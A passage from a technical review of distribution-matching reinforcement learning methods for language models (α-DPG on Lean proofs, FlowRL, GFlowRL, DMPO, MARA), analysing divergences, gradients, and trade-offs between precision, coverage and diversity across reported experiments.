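It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. For any α below 1 it stays finite on a filtered target, where reverse KL is infinite. α-DPG is f-DPG with this divergence, and its pseudo-reward is ((p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α). Kruszewski and colleagues drop the constant 1/(1 − α) and cap the rest at 10:

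R(x) = min((p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, 10)

As a baseline, they subtract the average R of the other proofs sampled for the same theorem.

A valid proof that is 100 times less likely under the policy than under the target has an R of 99 at α = 0, which the cap reduces to 10. Its R is 9 at α = 0.5, 0.58 at α = 0.9 and 0.005 at α = 0.999. A valid proof that already has the right probability gets 0 at every α, and an invalid one gets −1. Training with α = 0.999 therefore separates valid from invalid proofs but barely favors a valid proof that is too unlikely under the policy over one that already has the right probability.

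Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. Let s be the share of the policy's proofs that are valid, and π_valid the policy's distribution over valid proofs alone. Then

D_α(π, p) = (1 − s^α)/(α·(1 − α)) + s^α·D_α(π_valid, p)

The first term penalizes invalid proofs, and the second penalizes a wrong mixture of valid ones. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite. In their example, the target is an even split between two valid outputs. One policy produces each valid output 33% of the time and an invalid output 34% of the time. A second policy produces the valid outputs 80% and 10% of the time and an invalid output 10% of the time. At α = 0.1, the first policy is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.45 compared with 0.56 for the second. At α = 0.9, the first policy is much further away, with a divergence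 of 3.47 compared with 1.33.

### Rejection sampling as forward-KL training

Without the cap, α-DPG at α = 0 is ordinary DPG. If all samples come from the reference model, DPG reduces to training on the valid ones, apart from a factor of 1/Z. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so that much more common method belongs to the same family.

DPG instead samples from the current policy. The policy's pass rate rises during training, so DPG wastes fewer attempts. DPG also keeps drawing new proofs, whereas rejection sampling reuses a fixed pool that the model can overfit.

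The equivalence holds only within a single theorem, because 1/Z differs between theorems. With 128 attempts each, a theorem that the model proves half the time contributes about 64 proofs to the pool, and one that it proves 1% of the time contributes about one. To minimize the same average forward KL as DPG, the developer would have to weight each theorem's proofs by 1/Z. The Lean experiments include no rejection-sampling run, although one would have tested forward KL without importance weights and required little compute.

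### Training and baselines

The reference model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 2024 model trained to write Lean from examples but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The theorems came from a set of about 10,000 solvable problems in the Lean Workbook dataset, with 200 held out for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used four attempts at each of 128 theorems, so a typical theorem came up two or three times during training. Proofs could be up to 1,024 tokens long.

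For the December version, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated each Z from 128 attempts by the reference model and set it to 0.0001 if all of them failed. This required about 1.25 million extra proof attempts, twelve times as many as training used. For the conference version, they estimated Z from the four attempts in the current batch, which made the sampling budgets equal. In an ablation, the larger sample gave no clear advantage.

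The main RL baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers per problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and keeps PPO's clipping. The researchers used a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and ran it with and without a KL penalty. They also compared against RLOO, ReMax and GPG, which are simpler policy-gradient methods. ReMax subtracts the reward of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Two more baselines are designed to encourage diversity. Pass@k training rewards the success of a group of attempts, and the rank-bonus method gives extra credit to valid proofs that are unlikely under the policy.

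The table shows scores on the 200 test theorems as percentages. Premise entropy, from the conference version, measures how widely a model's citations are spread among lemmas and earlier theorems.

| Method | β | December: pass@1 | December: pass@256 | Conference: pass@1 | Conference: pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 54.2 | 86.0 | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
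| GRPO | 0 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GPG | 0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| RLOO | 0 | 71.8 | 83.5 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 2.45 |
| ReMax | 0 | 70.4 | 85.0 | 69.5 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| Rank bonus | 0.001 | 67.4 | 86.0 | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| Pass@k training | 0.001 | 54.8 | 87.0 | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO with penalty | 0.1 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | – | 58.9 | 88.0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
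| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | – | 59.8 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | – | 61.4 | 88.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | – | 62.6 | 87.0 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | – | 66.2 | 86.0 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | – | 73.0 | 83.5 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

### The frontier between precision and coverage

Unpenalized GRPO raised pass@1 by about 15 points over the untuned model but lowered pass@256 by more than five. The untuned model overtakes it at around 16 attempts. The pattern also occurs outside Lean. According to Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026), the developers of GRPO first noticed that RL can improve pass@1 without improving pass@k.

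Raising α moves α-DPG from high coverage toward high precision. Most of its models lie on or near the frontier, where no other model is better on both measures. Which model is preferable depends on how many attempts a user can make. The rank-bonus model does better than α = 0.25 with one attempt but worse with four or more.

At similar precision, the gaps between α-DPG and the best RL baselines are small. Each test theorem counts for half a percentage point. In the conference version, α = 0.9 and the rank bonus have equal coverage and differ by 0.7 points on pass@1. A run with α = 0.96 scored 69.6% on pass@1 and 86.0% on coverage, solving three more theorems than ReMax at nearly the same pass@1. The α = 0.25 model solved three more theorems than penalized GRPO, and its precision was 1.3 points higher.

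Neighboring runs differ by more than that. Raising α from 0.96 to 0.97 reduced the number of theorems proved by nine, for no apparent theoretical reason. The α with the best coverage also changed from 0.5 to 0.25 between the two versions. Even the untuned model's pass@1 rose by 1.1 points, too much for sampling noise over 51,200 attempts, so something in the evaluation must have changed. Since the conference version has 13 runs of α-DPG and only one or two of each baseline, α-DPG also had more chances of a lucky result. The broad trend from low to high α is much more reliable than the ranking of individual models.

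### Theorems lost and proofs repeated

Kruszewski and colleagues also tracked individual theorems. Before training, the reference model failed all 256 attempts on 27 of the 200 theorems. The model trained with α = 0.999 proved six of these but lost 16 that the reference model could prove. The reference model had proved 14 of those 16 in fewer than 20% of its attempts. The model trained with RLOO gained five and lost 15, and the one trained with α = 0.25 gained seven and lost three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as seven to three would occur about a third of the time, so the improvement over the reference model could be due to chance.

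Their GRPO chart shows 24 lost theorems, but it implies 75.5% coverage, while their main results report 81.0%. The lower figure matches older scores in the appendix of the December version, where the reference model's coverage was also lower. The main scores imply a net loss of 11 theorems. A lost theorem may also still be provable, since a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

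The entropy figures are consistent with this. A premise entropy of 4.14 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 63 premises, 3.87 to about 48, and GRPO's 2.60 to about 13. The entropy of tactics, the commands that break a goal into simpler ones, fell from 2.81 to 1.64 under GRPO and to 2.65 at α = 0.25. Across models, higher entropy went with higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. But these measures appear to cover all 256 attempts, and failed attempts that cite irrelevant lemmas also raise entropy, so fewer failures may explain some of the decline. Measuring entropy over valid proofs alone would show whether they do.

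Kruszewski and colleagues sampled 16 proofs of one theorem from each of several models. All 16 from the GRPO-trained model were identical. The reference model assigned high probability to all of the models' proofs. This supports the view that training reweights what the reference model can already do, but one theorem is little evidence for such a general claim.

### What the divergence explains

The improvement of α = 0.999 over GRPO is weak evidence about distribution matching, because α-DPG at that setting is almost exactly RLOO. Valid proofs have an R close to 0, invalid ones have −1, and the baseline is the average over the other attempts. In both versions of the paper, the two methods had identical coverage and α = 0.999 was 1.2 points more precise. However, in the conference version Kruszewski and colleagues mention a different number format, float16, only for α-DPG, so the implementations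 may not have matched.

Clipping or random variation is a more likely cause of the remaining gap between RLOO and GRPO than the difference in their baselines. The gap was only one theorem in the conference version. GRPO includes an attempt's own reward in the average and RLOO leaves it out, but with four attempts, an attempt's reward minus GRPO's average is always three-quarters of its reward minus RLOO's average. An optimizer such as Adam largely cancels a constant factor like this.

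Four of the seven baselines had no KL penalty (β = 0), and two had β = 0.001. The one run with a substantial penalty kept nearly as much coverage as α-DPG with low α, and slightly more premise entropy. Kruszewski and colleagues tried 13 values of α but only one substantial β, so they did not test whether varying β would produce a similar frontier.

The penalized run also stopped far from its optimum. At β = 0.1, over 99% of proofs sampled from the tilted target are valid for any theorem that the reference model proves at least 1% of the time, yet pass@1 reached only 61%. Low-α models stopped at about the same level, although their target contains no invalid proofs. Both kinds of model may have kept their proofs varied partly because they had changed less. Longer runs would show whether the variety survives as precision rises.

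Low α also changes which theorems training concentrates on. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so each valid proof has p/π = 1/Z, and hard theorems get far more weight than under RLOO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this weighting without any target distribution over proofs. Its method, MaxRL, maximizes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate s, whose gradient is

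∇log s = ∇pass@1 + (1/2)·∇pass@2 + (1/3)·∇pass@3 + …

so it improves coverage directly. To estimate this gradient, MaxRL divides the summed update from successful attempts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. In its experiments, MaxRL had a better trade-off between precision and coverage than GRPO and RLOO on every model and task tested.

α-DPG with α = 0 is especially close to MaxRL in the conference version. If Z comes only from the current four attempts, their four values of p/π must average 1. When one attempt is valid, its value is therefore 4, whether the policy has neglected that proof or overproduced it. The update is then the same as MaxRL's, up to a constant factor. The reference model affects the update only when at least two of the four attempts are valid, by shifting weight toward the proof that the policy has neglected more. A MaxRL run on the same theorems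 could separate the benefit of weighting hard theorems from the benefit of matching the target.

Neither version follows the exact forward-KL gradient at α = 0. In the December version, the cap limits p/π to 11, so from the first step it reduces the weight of every theorem with a pass rate below 9%. A theorem with a 1% pass rate should have an R of 99 but gets 10. In the conference version, p/π can't exceed 4, so the cap never applies, but estimating Z from so few attempts also distorts the weights. The experiments are better evidence for α-DPG as a practical method than for forward KL as an objective.

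### Informal mathematics and longer proofs

The December version of the paper by Kruszewski and colleagues includes two further experiments that the conference version omits. In one, they trained Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B on 2,304 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and tested it on another collection, Minerva. Pass@1 rose from 11.4% to 30.9% with GRPO and to 30.4% with RLOO. Coverage, measured by pass@256, was 61.0% with GRPO and 61.8% for the untuned model, so there was little loss to prevent. The best coverage was 64.7%, at α = 0.9, but pass@1 at that setting was 21.5%. RLOO had slightly lower coverage, 63.3%, but its pass@1 was about nine points higher, and most users would probably prefer that combination.

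Lower values of α did no better on Minerva, and Kruszewski and colleagues suspected this was because they had estimated Z from only four attempts. Their later ablation on Lean makes this explanation less likely, since estimates from four attempts worked about as well there as estimates from 128.

*DyJR* (2026) compared divergences as penalties that keep the policy near its own recent successes. The average score was 34.1 with Jensen–Shannon divergence, 32.5 with forward KL and 29.4 with reverse KL, compared with 29.8 for GRPO. Replacing the recent successes with a fixed reference lowered the Jensen–Shannon score to 31.7, a larger drop than switching to forward KL caused.

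The other additional experiment used Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B, a Lean model that could write up to 8,192 tokens. GRPO stopped improving after about eight attempts. α-DPG with α = 0.5 overtook it beyond 16 attempts and beat the untuned model at every number of attempts. These results are preliminary and cover only the two methods. Training on outputs this long became unstable in the usual bfloat16 number format, so the researchers had to switch to float16, which is more precise.

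## Reward-proportional training from 7 to 235 billion parameters

The largest published runs described as distribution matching use a squared-error loss from research on GFlowNets, rather than DPG or forward KL. Their developers contrast this loss with "reward-maximizing" methods such as PPO and GRPO. FlowRL (September 2025) applied it to mathematical reasoning in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GFlowRL, from Microsoft Research (July 2026), scaled it to 235 billion. Both reached higher accuracy than GRPO and produced more varied solutions. However, on samples drawn from the current model, the loss has the same gradient as KL-penalized RL, so a different divergence can't explain the gains.

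### Trajectory balance and its gradient

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) builds an object step by step and is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. Many early applications generated molecules, which can be assembled in several orders, so the loss has to account for every order. A text written from left to right has only one order. If the GFlowNet reward of a text is a(x)·exp(r(x)/β), sampling in proportion to it means sampling from the tilted target.

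The usual loss comes from *Trajectory balance* (2022). For a language model, it is the square of

δ(x) = log Ẑ + log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x)/β

where Ẑ is an estimate of the partition function Z. If δ(x) is zero for every output, the policy equals the tilted target and Ẑ equals Z.

To find the gradient, let c = log Ẑ − log Z be the error in the estimate. Then δ(x) = log(π(x)/p(x)) + c, and the gradient of δ(x)² is 2δ(x)·∇log π(x). Averaging over samples from the current policy gives

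E_π[∇δ²] = 2·E_π[log(π/p)·∇log π] + 2c·E_π[∇log π] = 2·∇KL(π||p)

The term with c vanishes because the average of ∇log π under π is zero. The result is twice the reverse-KL gradient, or −2/β times the gradient of the penalized reward. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues proved a more general version in *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022). They also showed that a learned log Ẑ acts as a running-average baseline, which changes the noise in the gradient but not its average.

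In the earlier three-output example, trajectory balance therefore weights the neglected third output by 2.78, as KL-penalized RL does, whereas DPG weights it by 16.1. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence in *FlowRL* and explain that they use reverse KL because they can sample only from the policy.

Trajectory balance differs from KL-penalized RL when the samples don't come from the current model, as with the stored answers that Bartoldson and colleagues used. The tilted target still minimizes the loss if the samples cover it, but the average gradient is no longer that of reverse KL, and an error in Ẑ no longer cancels out.

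Replacing the square in the loss with another function changes the divergence that training minimizes. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, derive a loss for every f-divergence. For forward KL, the loss is Δ + exp(−Δ) − 1, where Δ = log(π/p), and its on-policy gradient equals DPG's, with p/π − 1 as the pseudo-reward. In their experiments, including one on language models, mode-covering losses like this one produced policies with higher entropy. FlowRL and GFlowRL both use the squared loss.

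### Accuracy in mathematics and code

Zhu and colleagues adapted the loss to answers of up to 8,192 tokens. FlowRL divides log(π/a) by the answer's length, and a small network learns to predict log Z from the prompt. To compute the reward, FlowRL takes the answer's correctness, subtracts the average for all answers to the same prompt, and divides the result by their standard deviation. Because training reuses answers from a slightly older policy, FlowRL also multiplies each loss by a clipped importance weight. The paper's β of 15 multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/15.

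*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned log Z with an average over the answers to the current prompt and limited how far δ could be from zero. Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao worked on both methods.

The next table combines the two studies' results. The mathematics scores are for Qwen2.5 models and are averaged over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The code scores are for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the Codeforces score is a competitive programming rating.

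| Method | Math, 7B | Math, 32B | LiveCodeBench: average | LiveCodeBench: pass@16 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.02 | 22.68 | 30.68 | 49.46 | 887 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.52 | 27.14 | 30.46 | 52.68 | 1208 |
| PPO | 31.98 | 43.26 | 35.10 | 54.48 | 1403 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 | 32.75 | 52.32 | 1314 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 | 37.43 | 56.27 | 1549 |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 50.42 | 38.62 | 58.06 | 1646 |

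The mathematics scores measure only precision, while LiveCodeBench measures both precision and coverage. On LiveCodeBench, GFlowRL leads GRPO by 5.9 points with one attempt and 5.7 with 16. If GFlowRL mainly preserved variety, its lead should be larger with 16 attempts. This pattern differs from the Lean experiments, where methods traded precision for coverage.

With 14 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, which was trained with an improved version of GRPO. GFlowRL solved 257 of 408 problems when given 16 attempts at each, while DeepCoder solved 151. In one printed example, DeepCoder never produced a program, so unfinished answers may account for part of this gap.

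The baselines are less reliable than they look in the table. REINFORCE++ did worse with 32 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and on the MATH-500 benchmark the larger model ended eight points below its starting score. The PPO, GRPO and FlowRL figures in the GFlowRL paper are nearly identical to those of Zhu and colleagues, so Liu and colleagues evidently reused them. But FlowRL trained on 8 answers per prompt and GFlowRL on 16, and the two papers list different sampling settings for testing. The 5.3-point gap between them at 7B therefore can't be attributed to the new estimate of Z alone.

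Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, reran several methods with the same data, training software and number of answers per prompt. Their method, also called DISA, is FlowRL with log Z estimated before training. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that computes one importance ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
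|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| GSPO | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| FlowRL | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| DISA | 33.5 | 65.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, FlowRL's lead over GRPO shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.4. On Qwen3-4B, FlowRL leads GRPO by 15.4 points, but GSPO, which has no target distribution, leads GRPO by 13.3. The gaps of less than a point between FlowRL and DISA mean little, because another table in the same paper lists DISA at 61.3 instead of 65.5 for the same model and benchmarks.

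### Diversity as judged by a language model

Zhu and colleagues showed a language model 16 solutions to the same competition problem and asked it to rate their diversity from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means at least 14 solutions take essentially the same approach, and 5 means no approach is used in more than three. On the same scale, Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

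Wang and colleagues found the same ranking but much smaller gaps on Qwen2.5-7B, with 3.02 for GRPO, 3.40 for FlowRL and 3.72 for DISA. They used 8 solutions per problem, which may explain some of the difference in overall scores. The untrained model scored highest, at 3.90.

The judge counts approaches whether or not they work. Zhu and colleagues' trained 7B models succeed in only 9% to 15% of attempts on the 2024 AIME, one of the two contests used for this measure, so most of the variety the judge counts is among wrong solutions. Pass@k avoids this problem. On code, Wang and colleagues measured an average pass@16 of 51.5% for DISA and 50.8% for GRPO on Qwen3-4B, and 45.3% and 45.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. So judged diversity may overstate how much useful variety these methods keep.

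### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model activates only some of its parameters for each token. Liu and colleagues trained two such models, one that activates 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters and one that activates 22 billion of its 235 billion. FlowRL failed to converge on either model.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.52 | 75.78 | 78.32 |
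| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.29 | 82.40 | 83.35 |

At 235B parameters, GFlowRL scores 0.95 points higher than GRPO, with 30 training steps to GRPO's 100. Liu and colleagues stopped the GFlowRL run early because they lacked GPUs, while its scores were still rising. On each of the two AIME contests, the lead is about two more correct answers out of 480. These runs show that GFlowRL trains stably at this size and is at least competitive with GRPO. The paper gives no margin of error for them, and it doesn't report their diversity or pass@k, so they don't show whether GFlowRL keeps more variety.

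Liu and colleagues also trained models to provoke harmful answers from other models, a task with noisier rewards. FlowRL again failed to converge, while GFlowRL's attacks succeeded slightly more often than those of the best earlier method.

### Replacing Z with random noise

FlowRL's learned network was supposed to supply the partition function for each prompt. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced its output with random numbers from a normal distribution (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1) that matched the values the network had produced. Average accuracy at 7B was 36.19 with the random numbers and 35.63 with the learned network.

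The gradient derivation explains most of this. An error in log Z that doesn't depend on the answer only adds noise, and here it adds little. FlowRL's normalized rewards average zero for each prompt, so they already contain a baseline. When half the answers are correct, the reward term in δ is +15 or −15, so a random number of typical size 1 has little effect.

The learned values were also far from the true partition function. For that half-solved prompt, δ can reach zero on the correct answers only if log Z is close to 15, but the network's output averaged about 0.5. The network had learned a baseline, which the rewards already included.

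Larger errors in estimating log Z can still lower scores. When Wang and colleagues estimated it from the answers of a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a 235-billion-parameter one, DISA's score fell from 65.5 to 37.1. The random-noise result also did not hold at 32B, where accuracy was 44.73 with noise and 48.39 with the learned network. Each was run only once, so it is hard to tell whether model size or chance made the difference.

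Gradients were also very unstable with the learned network. In a public log of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found that the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. The smallest norm in the run was 158, whereas the average was 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL. Liu and colleagues list gradient clipping at a norm of 1 among their settings. If the logged run also used it, clipping scaled down every gradient, which would explain how FlowRL could learn despite this instability.

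GFlowRL estimates log Z as the average of r/β − log(π/a) over the 16 answers to a prompt. Substituting this average into δ leaves

δ(x) = −(penalized reward of x − average penalized reward)/β

This is policy-gradient training with the group's average as a baseline, as in GRPO, except that the KL penalty is part of the reward. The explosions stopped and did not return when Liu and colleagues removed the limit on δ, so the limit was not what prevented them.

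The most direct evidence that GFlowRL can match a distribution comes from an artificial test whose target was a mixture of three clusters in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO had concentrated on one cluster, FlowRL was still close to uniform with or without a learned Z, and GFlowRL had spread over several clusters. GRPO was run without a KL penalty, so its objective did not reward covering all three clusters, as a KL-penalized baseline's would have.

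### The target after dividing by length

Both methods divide log(π/a) by the number of tokens L, because the sum over thousands of tokens otherwise makes training unstable. Setting the modified δ to zero gives

log(π(x)/a(x)) = L·(r(x)/β − log Ẑ)

π(x) = a(x)·exp(L·r(x)/β)·exp(−L·log Ẑ)

If all answers have the same length L, this is a tilted target with penalty strength β/L. For 1,000-token answers, FlowRL's penalty strength of 1/15 becomes 1/15,000. With a 0/1 reward, the target then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(15,000), so it is effectively a filtered target.

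The effective penalty is correspondingly weak. If a 1,000-token answer has become exp(50) times as likely as under the reference model, its penalty is 50/(15 × 1,000), or about 0.003. By comparison, FlowRL's normalized rewards for a correct and a wrong answer differ by at least 2. FlowRL and GFlowRL are therefore close to RL without a KL penalty. As in the Lean experiments, reverse KL with such a small β does little to enforce the target's proportions among correct answers.

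When answer lengths vary, the factor exp(−L·log Ẑ) also distorts the target. Suppose the reference model answers correctly 25% of the time, and half of its correct answers have 500 tokens and half have 1,500. A filtered target would keep the even split. With this factor, each correct answer's probability is multiplied by exp(gL), where the constant g is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. The short answers become 1.83 times as likely and the long ones 6.17 times, so the long answers end up with 77% of the probability, although both kinds receive the same reward.

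Dividing by the length L also changes the effect of an error in log Z. The error contributes 2c·∇E_π[1/L] to the average gradient, which is not zero, so an estimate that is too high pushes the policy toward longer answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the distortion but consider it mild, because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. *PowerFlow* (2026) modifies trajectory balance to remove length bias.

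### What the ablations settle

Neither paper includes a run that differs from GRPO only in having a target distribution. The experiments that isolate a component mostly suggest that the optimizer accounts for the difference in results.

Without importance weights, FlowRL's 7B mathematics score falls from 35.63 to 26.71, well below GRPO and PPO. Correcting for outdated samples therefore raises the score by more than FlowRL's lead over either method. GSPO's result on Qwen3-4B also suggests that weighting whole answers can matter a lot, although GSPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B.

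FlowRL's accuracy depended somewhat on β. It was 31.34, below GRPO's score, when the paper's β was 5, and 34.41, 35.63 and 35.09 when it was 10, 15 and 30. GFlowRL's accuracy stayed between 36.4 and 38.2 for values from 1 to 15. One would expect such a flat curve if every setting produces a nearly filtered target.

GFlowRL's limit on δ is a second possible explanation. The paper's list of settings gives clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.28 under the same symbols as the bounds on δ. If these are the bounds on δ and the policy is still close to the reference model, the smallest possible magnitude of δ at GFlowRL's default β of 8 is 8/16, or 0.5, in a group of 16 with both correct and wrong answers. Every answer would then hit a bound, and the update would depend only on whether the answer was correct. The same would hold at β values of 5, 10 and 15, so those runs would differ by little more than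 chance.

Liu and colleagues report that removing this limit lowers accuracy from 40.92 to 37.02. However, they say all ablations ran for 100 steps, and 40.92 is the score of the main model, which could train for up to 300 steps. If the unclipped model also stopped at 100 steps, a fairer baseline is 38.2, the default setting's score in the β comparison, and the limit adds about 1.2 points rather than 3.9.

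Neither study tests length normalization separately. A useful experiment would give GRPO the same 16 answers, importance weights and limits as GFlowRL, then add a KL penalty of varying strength. If diversity and accuracy barely changed with the penalty, the target would not explain GFlowRL's gains.

### Matching within a group of answers

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL and try to approximate forward KL instead. Their method, DMPO, keeps GRPO's objective and adds the mean squared difference between two distributions over the eight answers sampled for a prompt. In the first, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r/α), where α plays the role of β. In the second, it is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token.

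DMPO was tested mainly on ten types of graph problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares a solution with that of a conventional solver and is zero if the solution is invalid. Many valid solutions exist, but few are close to the best, so a policy that keeps producing the first valid one it finds scores poorly. The table gives quality ratios for the graph problems and average accuracy for mathematics, in percent.

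| Method | Graph problems as text | Graph problems as images | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.1 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
| FlowRL | – | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 43.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

FlowRL does worse than GRPO on mathematics in this comparison, which is further evidence that its lead depends on the setup. DMPO's advantage grows when only the best of several attempts counts. With 16 attempts at the image problems, its quality ratio is 58.3%, compared with 51.9% for GRPO.

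Approximating forward KL probably doesn't explain these results. DMPO gives no weight to a solution that doesn't appear among the eight samples and, unlike DPG, gives no extra weight to one that does appear for being rare. DMPO's target also leaves out the reference model, and the GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't compare two ways of reaching the tilted target.

Averaging over tokens again makes the target much sharper than it looks. Li and colleagues give α as 1/15 in an appendix, so two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 should have shares in the ratio 4.5 to 1. To match that ratio, the better answer's log-probability per token must be higher by 1.5, which makes it exp(600) times as likely if both answers are 400 tokens long. The added term therefore mostly pushes the policy toward the best answer in the group, except among answers with equal rewards. That would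 improve the quality ratio without preserving variety, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' report that DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's.

On the image problems, the matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone, so the gain comes from combining them. Replacing squared error with Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 38.6%, although the target was the same.

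## Changing the target or the regularizer to keep diversity

Li and colleagues built DMPO on the view that reverse KL causes the loss of diversity, and Kruszewski and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their Lean experiments. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the cause is instead the target. They argue that the usual settings of KL-penalized RL specify a target with most of its probability on one kind of answer, so even perfect training would produce a narrow policy. If they are right, developers should change the reward or the reference model, because a different divergence would help little.

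### The ratio between two outputs

Dividing one output's probability under the tilted target by another's cancels the partition function:

p(x)/p(y) = [a(x)/a(y)]·exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better answer is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as likely under the target. With β = 0.1, the ratio is only 2.7. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse in the sense that every output keeps a nonzero probability, but that probability can be tiny, such as 10⁻⁴³.

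Suppose both answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, but the reference model gives the first 100 times the probability of the second. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 for every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't make the second correct answer more likely relative to the first. An entropy bonus of weight η does, because it makes the target proportional to a(x)^(β/(β+η))·exp(r(x)/(β+η)). Setting η equal to β reduces the ratio to 10 to 1.

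When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had 1.0 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In their runs, the more likely output did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

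The graded-reward case explains collapse better than the 0/1 case. Large differences in a graded reward produce a target narrower than the reference model. With a 0/1 reward, the target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, which is what Khalifa and colleagues wanted from a filtered target. GX-Chen and colleagues count this result as collapse because they call a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has high probability.

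The 0/1 target also cannot be the reason a trained model covers fewer of its training problems than the untrained one. For each problem, the target's pass rate is at least as high as the reference model's, so its pass@k is too, for every k. The drop in coverage must come from training that does not reach the target, or from setting β to zero, which leaves no unique target.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

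GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, MARA picks an anchor z, the answer with the highest reference probability among those whose reward exceeds a threshold. Every other answer x above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β·(log a(z) − log a(x))

Substituting this into the tilted target gives each good answer the same score, a(z)·exp(r(z)/β). The change in reward can be very small. In the 100-to-1 case with β = 0.01, raising the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.046 makes the target an even split.

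Giving every good answer equal probability is a questionable goal for long texts. Valid proofs with pointless extra steps far outnumber those without, so a policy that matched this target exactly would mostly write padded proofs. A filtered target avoids this because the reference model gives padded proofs little probability.

In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and both numbers earned the same reward. With the ordinary penalty and β from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. Many MARA runs produced both about equally often.

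This result is weaker evidence against the target than it looks. The ordinary target keeps the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a well-trained policy would still have produced both unless the untrained model almost never wrote one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues also report that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the untrained model, which implies that some settled on 2. The target gives 1 a higher probability than 2 at every β, so it cannot explain those runs.

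A second test used Qwen3-1.7B, trained on open-ended chat prompts with a learned reward model. A different reward model scored the trained model's answers, and another measure counted how many were functionally distinct.

| Method | Training reward | Second reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
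| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward model's score and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers. The forward-KL version of MARA is about two standard errors ahead of RLOO on both, while the reverse-KL version's lead in distinct answers could be due to noise. Neither version recovered the semantic diversity that training had removed.

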